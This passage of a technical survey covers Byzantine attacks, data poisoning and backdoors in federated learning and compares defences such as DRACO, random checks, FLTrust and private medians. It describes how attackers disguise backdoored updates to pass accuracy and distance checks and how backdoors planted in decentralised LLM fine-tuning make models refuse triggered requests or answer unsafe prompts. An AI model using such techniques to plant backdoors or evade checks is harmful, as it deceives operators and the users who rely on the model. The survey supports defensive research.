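The worker in the first row follows the procedure but picked its data in advance. Changing one of the first worker's 100 examples then reverses the direction of training. The losses are linear, so the gradients stay the same in later rounds, and the runs with and without the change drift apart by 1.0 times the learning rate per round. No choice of poisoned data could raise this factor above 1.01. The Byzantine worker raises it to 3.0 because it can send values that no real data would produce and can change its message when it sees the first worker's gradient change.

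For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that poisoned data add a term proportional to f/(n − f) to the stability bound. If at least a third of workers are Byzantine, they can add a term of order √(f/(n − 2f)). With n = 17 workers, these expressions are 0.55 and 1.10 for f = 6, and 0.89 and 2.83 for f = 8. The paper also constructs data for which the generalisation error is proportional to this instability. On such data, Byzantine workers can harm predictions on new data more than any poisoned dataset can. Earlier work had found that the two kinds of attack affect training loss similarly.

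The proof covers only SMEA, convex losses and attackers who make up at least a third of the workers. In a simulation of the same construction with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from 1 to 7, but nobody has proved whether the gap is more than a constant factor when attackers make up less than a third of the workers. The results describe the worst data the researchers could construct, so they don't predict how much accuracy an ordinary network would lose.

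### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

Neural networks give a more concrete example of the same problem. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained networks on randomly labelled images until the networks had memorised the labels, then continued training from this starting point with the correct labels. The table shows test accuracies in per cent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. In every row, the network classified nearly all its training images correctly from both starting points.

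| Training method | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on small batches | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With a penalty on large parameters | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With altered copies and the penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 |

With the plain method, both models in the first row reach the lowest possible classification error on the training data, but one is 29 percentage points worse on new images. Training from the bad start changed the parameters by only about 21 per cent of their final length, compared with 95 per cent from a random start. It changed the model just enough to fit the correct labels and left the rest of what the network had memorised largely intact.

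If Byzantine workers could create such a starting point, they could then leave, and the honest workers would train the model to a poor solution without them. The gradient would vanish, and the model would pass the curvature test and even satisfy a bound on the excess training loss. But the experiment had no Byzantine workers, and Liu and colleagues controlled the whole first phase. Attackers could also control that phase under plain averaging. Under a robust rule, they would have to make the model memorise false labels while honest updates worked against them, and the descent inequality rules out such progress wherever the honest gradient is longer than Δ.

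The researchers also built the bad starting point from the training images, which attackers in federated learning normally can't see. Ordinary good practice, shown in the last row of the table, almost removed the effect. Bad global minima therefore show that low training loss doesn't guarantee a good solution, but they are weak evidence that Byzantine workers can exploit this in a well-run system.

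### Why a backdoor hardly changes the average loss

A backdoor affects few inputs, so it adds little to the average loss on honest data. Suppose one honest example in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on such examples by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.0001. The honest gradient that works against the backdoor is also small because it includes the same factor of 1/100,000. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the backdoor doesn't change the honest loss, and training on that data doesn't directly counteract it.

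For example, a model with two parameters might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if a photograph shows a certain hat and 0 otherwise. If no honest worker has a photograph of the hat, the loss on honest data doesn't depend on w₂, so an attacker who sets w₂ controls the prediction for every photograph with the hat.

The coordinate-wise median would block this attack, because every honest worker sends a gradient of exactly 0 for w₂. In a neural network, however, the same parameters process common and rare inputs, so honest gradients differ in nearly every parameter. Attackers can hide many small changes among those differences.

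Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove that a backdoor can leave all ordinary predictions unchanged. For each example, a layer of a fully connected network receives a list of values. If these lists are linearly independent, some change to the layer's weights alters its output for the backdoor examples and no others. The change is small if the network is vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Linear independence requires each list to have at least as many values as there are examples, so 50,000 training images would require at least 50,000 values. Attackers can succeed with fewer because they don't need to keep every ordinary prediction exactly the same.

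### One wrong image under Krum and the median

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) had a single attacker try to make a network classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Ten workers with similar data trained the network on Fashion-MNIST. Under plain averaging, the malicious worker trained on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten. Within a few rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still performed well on other images.

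A server that tests each update separately could notice this attack, because the malicious worker's own model was far less accurate than the global one. The attacker therefore extended its objective to

$$\lambda L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{own}}+\rho\,\|\delta-\bar\delta\|$$

Here L_target is the loss on the sandal with the wrong label, L_own is the loss on the attacker's correctly labelled data, δ is the attacker's update, and δ̄ is the honest workers' average contribution in the previous round. In a refined version, the attacker alternated between steps that taught the wrong label and steps that made the update look normal, and passed both the accuracy check and a check on distances between updates in almost every round.

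Bhagoji and colleagues also tested the simple and alternating attacks against two robust rules.

| Rule | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Simple, update doubled | Krum chose it in 34 of 40 rounds, and overall accuracy became very low |
| Krum | Alternating, update doubled | Krum chose it in 26 of 40 rounds, the attack succeeded and the model performed well |
| Coordinate-wise median | Simple, no multiplication | Confidence in the wrong answer was near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the model performed well |
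| Coordinate-wise median | Alternating | The attack failed |

Krum helps this attacker because it uses a single update without averaging, so the attacker no longer has to outweigh nine other workers. The median result is more surprising, since one worker in ten can move each parameter's median only slightly, but many slight shifts were evidently enough to change how the network classified one image. A network with 91 per cent accuracy misclassifies about 900 of the 10,000 test images anyway, so a single error is a modest achievement, although the attacker chose both the image and the wrong label.

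### Replacing the whole model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues targeted whole classes of inputs. Their attacker trains a complete model X that performs well on ordinary data and contains the backdoor, then makes the server adopt it using the same algebra that gives one worker control of plain averaging. In these experiments, the server adds one hundredth of the sum of the updates to the current model w, so the attacker sends 100(X − w). Near the end of training, the honest updates almost cancel one another, so the attacker doesn't need to predict them.

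In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 100 workers per round. The backdoor made the model classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. After one attacker had taken part in one round, the model classified almost all such cars as birds, and its ordinary accuracy was unaffected.

In a second task, about 80,000 workers trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and the attacker wanted certain sentences to end with a word of its choice. Eight compromised workers were enough for an average success rate of 50 per cent. With poisoned data alone, the attacker needed far more workers. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000.

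After the attacker left, backdoors triggered by common sentences disappeared sooner than those triggered by rare ones, probably because honest workers' posts contained sentences similar to the common ones. Most of the word-prediction model's parameters describe individual words, and a worker updates these only for words in its own posts. A backdoor that depends on a rare sentence can therefore survive many rounds of honest training.

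Norm bounding can easily counter an update multiplied by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues respond by adding a term to the attacker's objective that penalizes suspicious updates, which weakens the attack somewhat. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement highly effective but "less realistic" in practical systems. It also notes that the slower alternative, repeated small updates from one worker, may fade as honest training overwrites them.

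### Rare inputs

Wang and colleagues did not need enormous updates because they chose triggers that honest data rarely include with the correct label. Their attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. These inputs are real and easy to classify, but were absent from the original training sets.

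Some attackers just trained on a mix of ordinary and mislabelled examples. Others also kept their updates short by moving their model back towards the global one whenever it strayed beyond a fixed distance. One attacker took part in every tenth round. The table combines the results for planes and tweets. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that can average several of the selected updates.

| Server's defence | Mislabelled data only | Mislabelled data and short updates |
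|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Geometric median | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Krum | Failed | Succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Failed on planes, succeeded on tweets | Succeeded |

The attacks worked even when 0.5 to 1 per cent of workers were malicious, though fewer attackers took longer to establish the backdoor. The attacks were weaker when honest workers had some of the same images with correct labels, because the honest workers' training then erased the backdoor.

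Krum appeared to succeed against mislabelled data, but it also excluded honest workers. In one test, ten honest workers held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of them. In another, it rejected an honest worker with 588 correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes, and the global model classified such planes badly. As in the three-worker example, the server could not tell unusual honest data from an attack. The survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) lists the coordinate-wise median, Bulyan and a geometric-median rule as defences against general damage but not against targeted attacks.

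### Backdoors in shared language models

Recent attacks still combine good performance on ordinary inputs with a chosen response to a trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image editor to add natural-looking triggers, such as black sunglasses on a person in a photograph. Other work examines *fine-tuning*, in which participants adapt an existing language model to new data. *FedGraph* (2026) notes that a larger choice of triggers makes backdoors in language models harder to detect, and calls their effect on federated fine-tuning "underexplored".

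When training has no central server, honest participants can spread a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies participants who exchange *adapters*, small sets of parameters added to the model, with their neighbours. In the paper's example, the backdoored model answers normal questions but refuses any request containing the invented word "BadMagic". A participant that combines a backdoored adapter with its own absorbs part of the backdoor and passes it on in the next round. A defence therefore has to work at the attacker's direct neighbours, before they relay the backdoor.

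*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies another arrangement, where each participant trains a different group of layers. The attacker controls one group in the middle of the network and can't see or change the rest. It prepares a backdoored version of the model in advance, then gradually adds the backdoor to its own layers during fine-tuning to try to make the model answer unsafe prompts. Aggregation rules don't help here because they compare several updates to the same parameters, and only one participant updates each group of layers.

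### When corrupted data can replace corrupted gradients

Many real attackers can tamper with their own data but not with the training software. The experiments don't make clear how much this limits them. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal had no effect on Bhagoji and colleagues' network, but mislabelled planes did create a backdoor. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which attackers who can tamper only with their data can reach the same models as those who can also tamper with the software.

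Their setting is personalised learning, in which each worker i has its own model θᵢ and a common model w connects them. In one version, training minimises

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\sum_i\|w-\theta_i\|^2$$

Each worker fits θᵢ to its data and sends the gradient 2λ(w − θᵢ), which pulls the common model towards its own. Let λ be ½, and suppose three honest workers have so much data that their models stay at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The gradients are then the same as in the earlier example of plain averaging, where the attacker brought the model to 5 by imitating a worker whose data fit 14. If the attacker fabricates enough examples that fit 14, its own model ends up near 14 and the common model near 5, even though the attacker computes all its gradients correctly.

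The general theorem follows the same steps, from a gradient to a model and from the model to a dataset. It says that a worker can bring the common model to a target with false gradients if and only if it can come arbitrarily close to that target with false data. Three conditions must hold:

- Any worker with enough consistent data obtains a model arbitrarily close to the one that generated the data, whatever the other workers' data are.
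- The workers' losses are convex and the learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle down to a limit.

Linear and logistic regression meet the first condition. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping two units changes the parameters without changing any prediction, so the data don't determine a unique parameter setting. The theory covers the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, provided the attacker can produce inputs with whatever internal features it needs.

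The theorem sets no limit on how much false data an attack needs or how unusual that data must be. In linear regression, a single false example is enough, but its magnitude grows with the number of workers and its label grows with the square of that number. A simple outlier check could therefore find it. In a test on MNIST, 2,000 fabricated images were enough for an effective attack against 60,000 honest ones.

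When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the unsquared distance, their gradient attack failed on MNIST. This change puts a fixed limit on how strongly each worker can pull the model, as the geometric median does. The equivalence between false data and false gradients still holds, since the limit applies to both.

Even so, attackers who only alter data have some influence over any algorithm. The theorem implies that when 4 of 17 workers are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the common model and the honest average will be less than 4/13 of the largest distance between two honest workers' preferred models.

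Boudou and colleagues explain that this equivalence does not apply to training with robust aggregation rules such as theirs, so it does not contradict the finding that Byzantine workers can harm generalisation more than poisoned data. The equivalence also concerns where the common model can end up if the attacker may fabricate unlimited data, whereas the generalisation finding concerns stability, meaning how strongly the result of training depends on one honest example.

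### What loss and accuracy can reveal

Poor generalisation is easy to detect if the operator has honest test data and knows what accuracy to expect. The network that scored 56 per cent on new CIFAR-10 images had perfect training accuracy, so the operator could find the problem only by testing it. On a new task where the expected accuracy is unknown, the operator might blame a low test score on the data or the size of the network.

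A backdoor usually leaves loss and accuracy on honest data almost unchanged. If the trigger appears in one input in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing it. Even a backdoor that affects one input in 1,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a test of this size, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 91 per cent by about 0.3 points.

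Testing each update separately catches crude attacks such as Bhagoji and colleagues' simple one, but their alternating version passed this check too. The researchers also compared images that highlight which parts of a picture influenced a network's decision, and found almost no visible difference between those for a clean model and those for a corrupted one.

Finding an unknown backdoor is hard in general. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network agrees with a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and some backdoors are easy to find. An operator who tests the model on correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes would notice that backdoor immediately. But an attacker can also choose a trigger that appears only when the attacker supplies it, such as a special hat, so honest test data will not contain it.

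## What does the server need beyond robust aggregation to rule out steering?

Robust aggregation rules use only the updates, so an attacker that imitates an honest worker with unusual data always keeps some influence. To remove that influence, the server needs another source of information. It can have several workers compute the same gradient, have workers check one another's calculations, or compare updates with data it trusts. The first two methods need shared data, and privacy protections can interfere with the third.

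### Computing every gradient several times

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, let the server outvote false gradients. The simpler of their two schemes works as follows:

1. The server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives each group a share of the training examples.
2. Every worker in a group computes the gradient on the same examples.
3. The server adopts the vector that most of the group sent, then adds up the results of all groups.

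With one Byzantine worker, each group has three members. If the correct gradient is 1.1 and the attacker sends −11, the server receives 1.1, 1.1 and −11, and adopts 1.1. The two honest copies would also outvote a subtler value such as 1.09. With only two copies, 1.1 and 1.09, the server couldn't tell which was right. Chen and colleagues prove that, with f Byzantine workers, no scheme can guarantee the exact sum with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average.

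Every step is therefore the same as it would be without attackers, and so is the final model. Ordinary convergence proofs still apply, and the attackers can't push the model to a different minimum. This requires extra computation, and the table shows the seconds per round for a 152-layer network with 45 workers, 5 of them Byzantine.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
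|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

Computing the gradients took almost 13 times as long as under plain averaging, but the total time only slightly more than doubled because communication took up so much of each round. The computation each worker does grows with f. With 7 Byzantine workers among 15, every worker has to process the whole batch, so dividing the work saves no computing time.

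This method can't be used in federated learning, because two other people would need copies of one person's photographs to compute the same gradient. Its guarantee also doesn't cover bad data. Chen and colleagues define an adversarial worker as one that doesn't return the correct gradient for its assigned examples. If those examples have wrong labels, all the honest workers in the group return the same poisoned gradient, which wins the vote.

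### Checking a few workers at random

Spot checks need much less computation. Gorbunov and colleagues designed theirs for volunteers who train a model on public data without a central server. Each round has five steps:

1. Public random seeds determine which examples each worker uses.
2. Each worker computes its gradient and publishes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that commits the worker to those exact numbers.
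3. The workers combine their gradients with centred clipping, which limits the damage in any one round.
4. They jointly generate random numbers that nobody can predict, and use them to choose m validators and m workers to check.
5. Each validator recomputes one chosen worker's gradient and compares it with the published hash.

If the validator's result doesn't match the worker's, the validator accuses the worker and everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the worker if the accusation is correct and the validator if it is false. Recomputation proves bad behaviour however small the deviation, whereas SafeguardSGD infers it from statistics. A Byzantine validator can cover for another attacker, but neither can know in advance when this will happen.

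An attacker can still do some harm before the others ban it. With 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine, and one check per round, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker is 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75 per cent, so that attacker can expect to cheat about 27 times. If all seven cheat in every round, it takes about 37 rounds on average to ban the last of them.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this case with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds, then attacked together. The honest workers usually banned all of them within 150 rounds, and the model regained its earlier accuracy. One check per round was enough against every attack except the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough*. Those required two checks per round, which used an eighth of the computing power. In a separate test on a language model, the loss recovered much faster than it would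 have if training had restarted.

For a target gradient length ε, the number of rounds needed is of order

$$\frac{L(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L(F(w_0)-F^*)\,\sigma^2}{n\,\varepsilon^4}+\frac{n f\sigma^2}{m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Only the last term comes from the attackers. It adds rounds but no error floor, and as ε gets smaller, the second term outgrows it. The proof assumes that at most about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, far fewer than in the experiments.

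The theorem bounds only the gradient, so it doesn't rule out attackers quickly pushing the model into a worse valley. On the tilted two-valley curve, two attackers among five workers needed eight rounds to get the model over the ridge. If one random check per round were possible there, the chance of catching neither attacker in time would be 0.7⁸, or 6 per cent. At a tenth of the learning rate, the push would take about 70 rounds, and that chance would be almost zero. With frequent checks and small steps, attackers could therefore do little more than delay training.

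Banned attackers could return under new names. Gorbunov and colleagues propose counting newcomers' updates only after they have computed correct gradients for many consecutive rounds, so that an attacker's influence depends on its computing power rather than on how many accounts it opens.

In federated learning, a validator would need the other worker's private data to check its gradients. A cryptographic proof of correct computation could keep that data secret, but the attacker in the three-worker example would still pass, because it computes its gradients correctly on data it made up. With public data, a worker that changes labels fails the check, because the validator uses the original labels. But if somebody has poisoned the public dataset itself, every worker computes the same poisoned gradients and no check fails.

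### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server can do something similar in federated learning if its operator collects a small, clean dataset. *Zeno* (2018) scores each update using estimates of the loss and prefers the updates with the best scores. It is meant to tolerate any number of faulty workers, because the server no longer relies on a majority.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare directions instead. In each round, the server computes its own update g₀ on the trusted data and gives worker i's update gᵢ the trust score

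$$T_i=\max\left(0,\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or further apart. The server then shortens or lengthens every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with these scores as weights:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Huge updates no longer help an attacker, and updates that point against g₀ have no effect. So whenever any score is positive, R has a positive component along g₀. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the loss on the trusted data then falls, even if most workers are Byzantine. In the ridge example, the attackers could not push the model uphill if the trusted data had the same loss curve as the honest workers.

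They can still push it sideways. Suppose the honest updates all point along g₀ and the f attackers choose the same angle to it. A larger angle gives each attacker a stronger sideways push but a lower weight. At the best compromise, the aggregate deviates from g₀ by an angle ψ with

$$\sin\psi=\frac{f}{2n-f}$$

One attacker among 10 workers can turn the step by 3 degrees, and six can turn it by 25. Even a small turn could determine which valley the model enters just beyond a saddle point, where the loss falls on both sides.

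A mismatch between the trusted data and the honest workers' data can do harm without any attacker. Suppose the three honest workers' losses are lowest at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and the loss on the trusted data is lowest at 2.3. A model that starts at 3 moves left and stops at 2.3, because g₀ is zero there and the server scales every other update to the length of g₀. The honest workers would all move the model further left, towards 2.0, but their updates no longer have any effect, so training minimizes the loss on the trusted data instead of the honest workers' objective.

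A large network can fit 100 trusted examples in many ways, and the workers' updates help determine which of these solutions training reaches. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that the workers' contribution can be large. An 18-layer network trained on 100 trusted images alone reached at most 29 per cent accuracy. For federated training with the same trusted set, the paper reports about 84 per cent in one passage and 89 to 91 per cent in another, although 60 per cent of the workers had swapped labels. Increasing the trusted set from 100 to 2,000 images made little difference. The workers in this test had similar data, which suits the method.

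Cao and colleagues also report good results with fewer than 100 trusted examples. On a version of MNIST, their model had an error rate of 4 per cent with 60 per cent of workers malicious, the same as plain averaging without an attack. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and optimised their updates against it. However, they tried to reverse the direction of learning, which the trust score is best at preventing, so the result is little evidence that the method would stop attackers who gradually push training sideways towards a chosen model. Cao and colleagues limit their claim to trusted data that don't differ too much from the overall training data.

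Meeting that condition is the main practical difficulty. *FL-OA* criticises the need for a clean dataset at the server, and points out that giving the dataset to an outside auditor doesn't make it resemble the data on people's devices. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* also takes its reference direction from a small trusted dataset. The operator keeps this dataset separate from the workers' private data, which makes the method compatible with federated learning, but the trusted data may not match the workers' data.

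One response is to use several local references. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) calculates trust scores at intermediate servers, each responsible for a group of workers with similar data. On CIFAR-10, it reports an improvement of more than 50 per cent over FLTrust under two attacks. This suggests that using a single reference was a weakness when workers' data differed, although the operator needs suitable trusted data for every group.

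Trusted data offer less protection against backdoors. Cao and colleagues report that their method withstood an attack that enlarges backdoored updates, but rescaling counters that enlargement. A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the model has a separate parameter for a certain hat, trusted photographs without the hat give that parameter a gradient of zero. One attacker among 10 could then move it by about 0.05 for every unit that training moves the useful parameter, and six could move it by 0.47. Neither shift would change the loss on the trusted data.

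### How privacy weakens these checks

Updates can reveal what is in a worker's data, so many systems hide them from the server. With *secure aggregation*, workers mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server can recover only the total. If four workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −11, the server gets −8, the same total as if four honest workers had each sent −2. It can still calculate the average, but averaging gives one worker full control. It cannot calculate a median or a trust score, or run Krum, Bulyan or SafeguardSGD, because these all need the individual updates.

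*Differential privacy* protects what the server publishes. It requires that changing one worker's data has little effect on the probability of any result:

$$\Pr[A(D)\in Q]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in Q]+\delta$$

Here A is the training algorithm, Q is any set of possible results, and ε and δ are now privacy limits. In the *user-level* version, D and D′ differ in one worker's entire dataset. With ε = 0.5, the probability of a result in Q can rise by at most a factor of about 1.65, plus δ. Algorithms meet this requirement by adding random noise, and where they add it matters a great deal.

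When workers add noise to their updates for privacy, malicious updates become harder to tell from honest ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 80,000 parameters adds 8 to the squared spread of the honest updates. With 4 of 17 workers Byzantine, even an aggregation rule with the smallest possible κ may then err by 1.9, nearly twice the length of a true gradient of length 1. Momentum averages out some of this noise, but stronger privacy requires more of it.

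A trusted server can instead aggregate the original updates and add noise to the result. The honest updates then stay as close together as before, and an attacker cannot choose the direction of the noise. But the server must add enough noise to conceal any one worker's effect. If updates have a length of at most C, replacing one of them changes the average by at most 2C/n. The same replacement can change the output of a robust rule far more, because the rule may select different workers.

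Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, reduce this effect by mixing each worker's momentum mᵢ with the previous published aggregate:

$$M_i^t=\beta\,\tilde R^{\,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,m_i^t$$

The server applies the robust rule to these mixtures and then adds the noise. The first part of each mixture is already public, so only the second part can reveal anything new. With β = 0.9, a worker's message has a tenth of its former weight in the round, so the server needs correspondingly less noise.

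They also prove a limit for every algorithm that combines user-level privacy with resistance to Byzantine workers. For some strongly convex problems, the expected squared gradient at the final model is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2+\Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

The first term is the error Byzantine workers can cause when honest workers hold different data. The second is the error that privacy adds, which rises with the number of parameters d and falls with the square of the number of honest workers. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes 80,000 parameters, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and one Byzantine worker in ten.

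| Workers | Byzantine term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10G² | 0.05G² |
| 3,000 | 0.10G² | 0.56G² |

The two aims interact through the factor 1 + f/n, which is always below 1.5. This factor is negligible in a bound that ignores constants, so the limit is essentially the sum of the separate terms for privacy and robustness. For strongly convex losses, the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues reaches this limit up to a constant factor. Combining privacy and robustness therefore need not severely degrade the model if there are many workers and they trust the server with their updates.

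### A private median without a trusted server

Cryptography can replace the trusted server, but robust rules rely on sorting and comparing numbers, which is slow when the numbers are secret. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, avoid sorting by finding the median through a series of counts. For each parameter, the workers start with a range that contains all permitted values and repeat three steps:

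1. Each worker states in secret whether its value is at most p, the midpoint of the range.
2. Small committees of workers add up the answers and include random noise in the total, without seeing any individual answer.
3. If more than half of the workers answered yes, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

Suppose four honest workers have the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one attacker always answers yes. Without noise, a search between −2 and 2 counts one yes at p = 0 and moves up, then counts three at p = 1 and moves down. It converges to 1.0, which is also the median the server would get if the attacker had sent the value −11. An attacker can give inconsistent answers from one count to the next, but it still has only one vote in each. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of workers, so the noise matters less in a large system.

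The committees form a tree, and the size of each is proportional to log n. Members hold only fragments of the secret answers, and a group that is too small learns nothing by combining them. Touat and colleagues tested the system with up to a million workers and report that the busiest worker communicated almost a thousand times less than with the closest alternative. The system assumes that fewer than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine and that the attacker chooses which ones to corrupt before the protocol starts.

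The system hides each worker's updates, so nobody can build up a record that would expose a persistent bias. Hiding them also doesn't make the median any more robust to false updates or poisoned data.

### Which methods rule out steering?

| Method | Can false updates steer training? | What happens to poisoned data? | Does it work with private data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant computation | No | They pass unnoticed | No |
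| Random checks | Only until the attackers are banned | They pass if they are in the shared dataset | No |
| Trusted server data | Yes, within limits | Updates that point away from the reference lose weight | Yes, if the server sees each update |
| Private median | Yes, as under an ordinary median | They can shift the median within its usual range | Yes |

Only redundant computation completely rules out steering by false updates. Random checks nearly do so when steps are small, because the checks catch attackers before they can move the model far. Both methods require other workers to have access to the same data, which federated learning is designed to prevent. The methods that federated learning permits can only narrow the attackers' choices. How much they do so depends on how well the trusted data represent the honest workers, or on how closely the honest workers agree.
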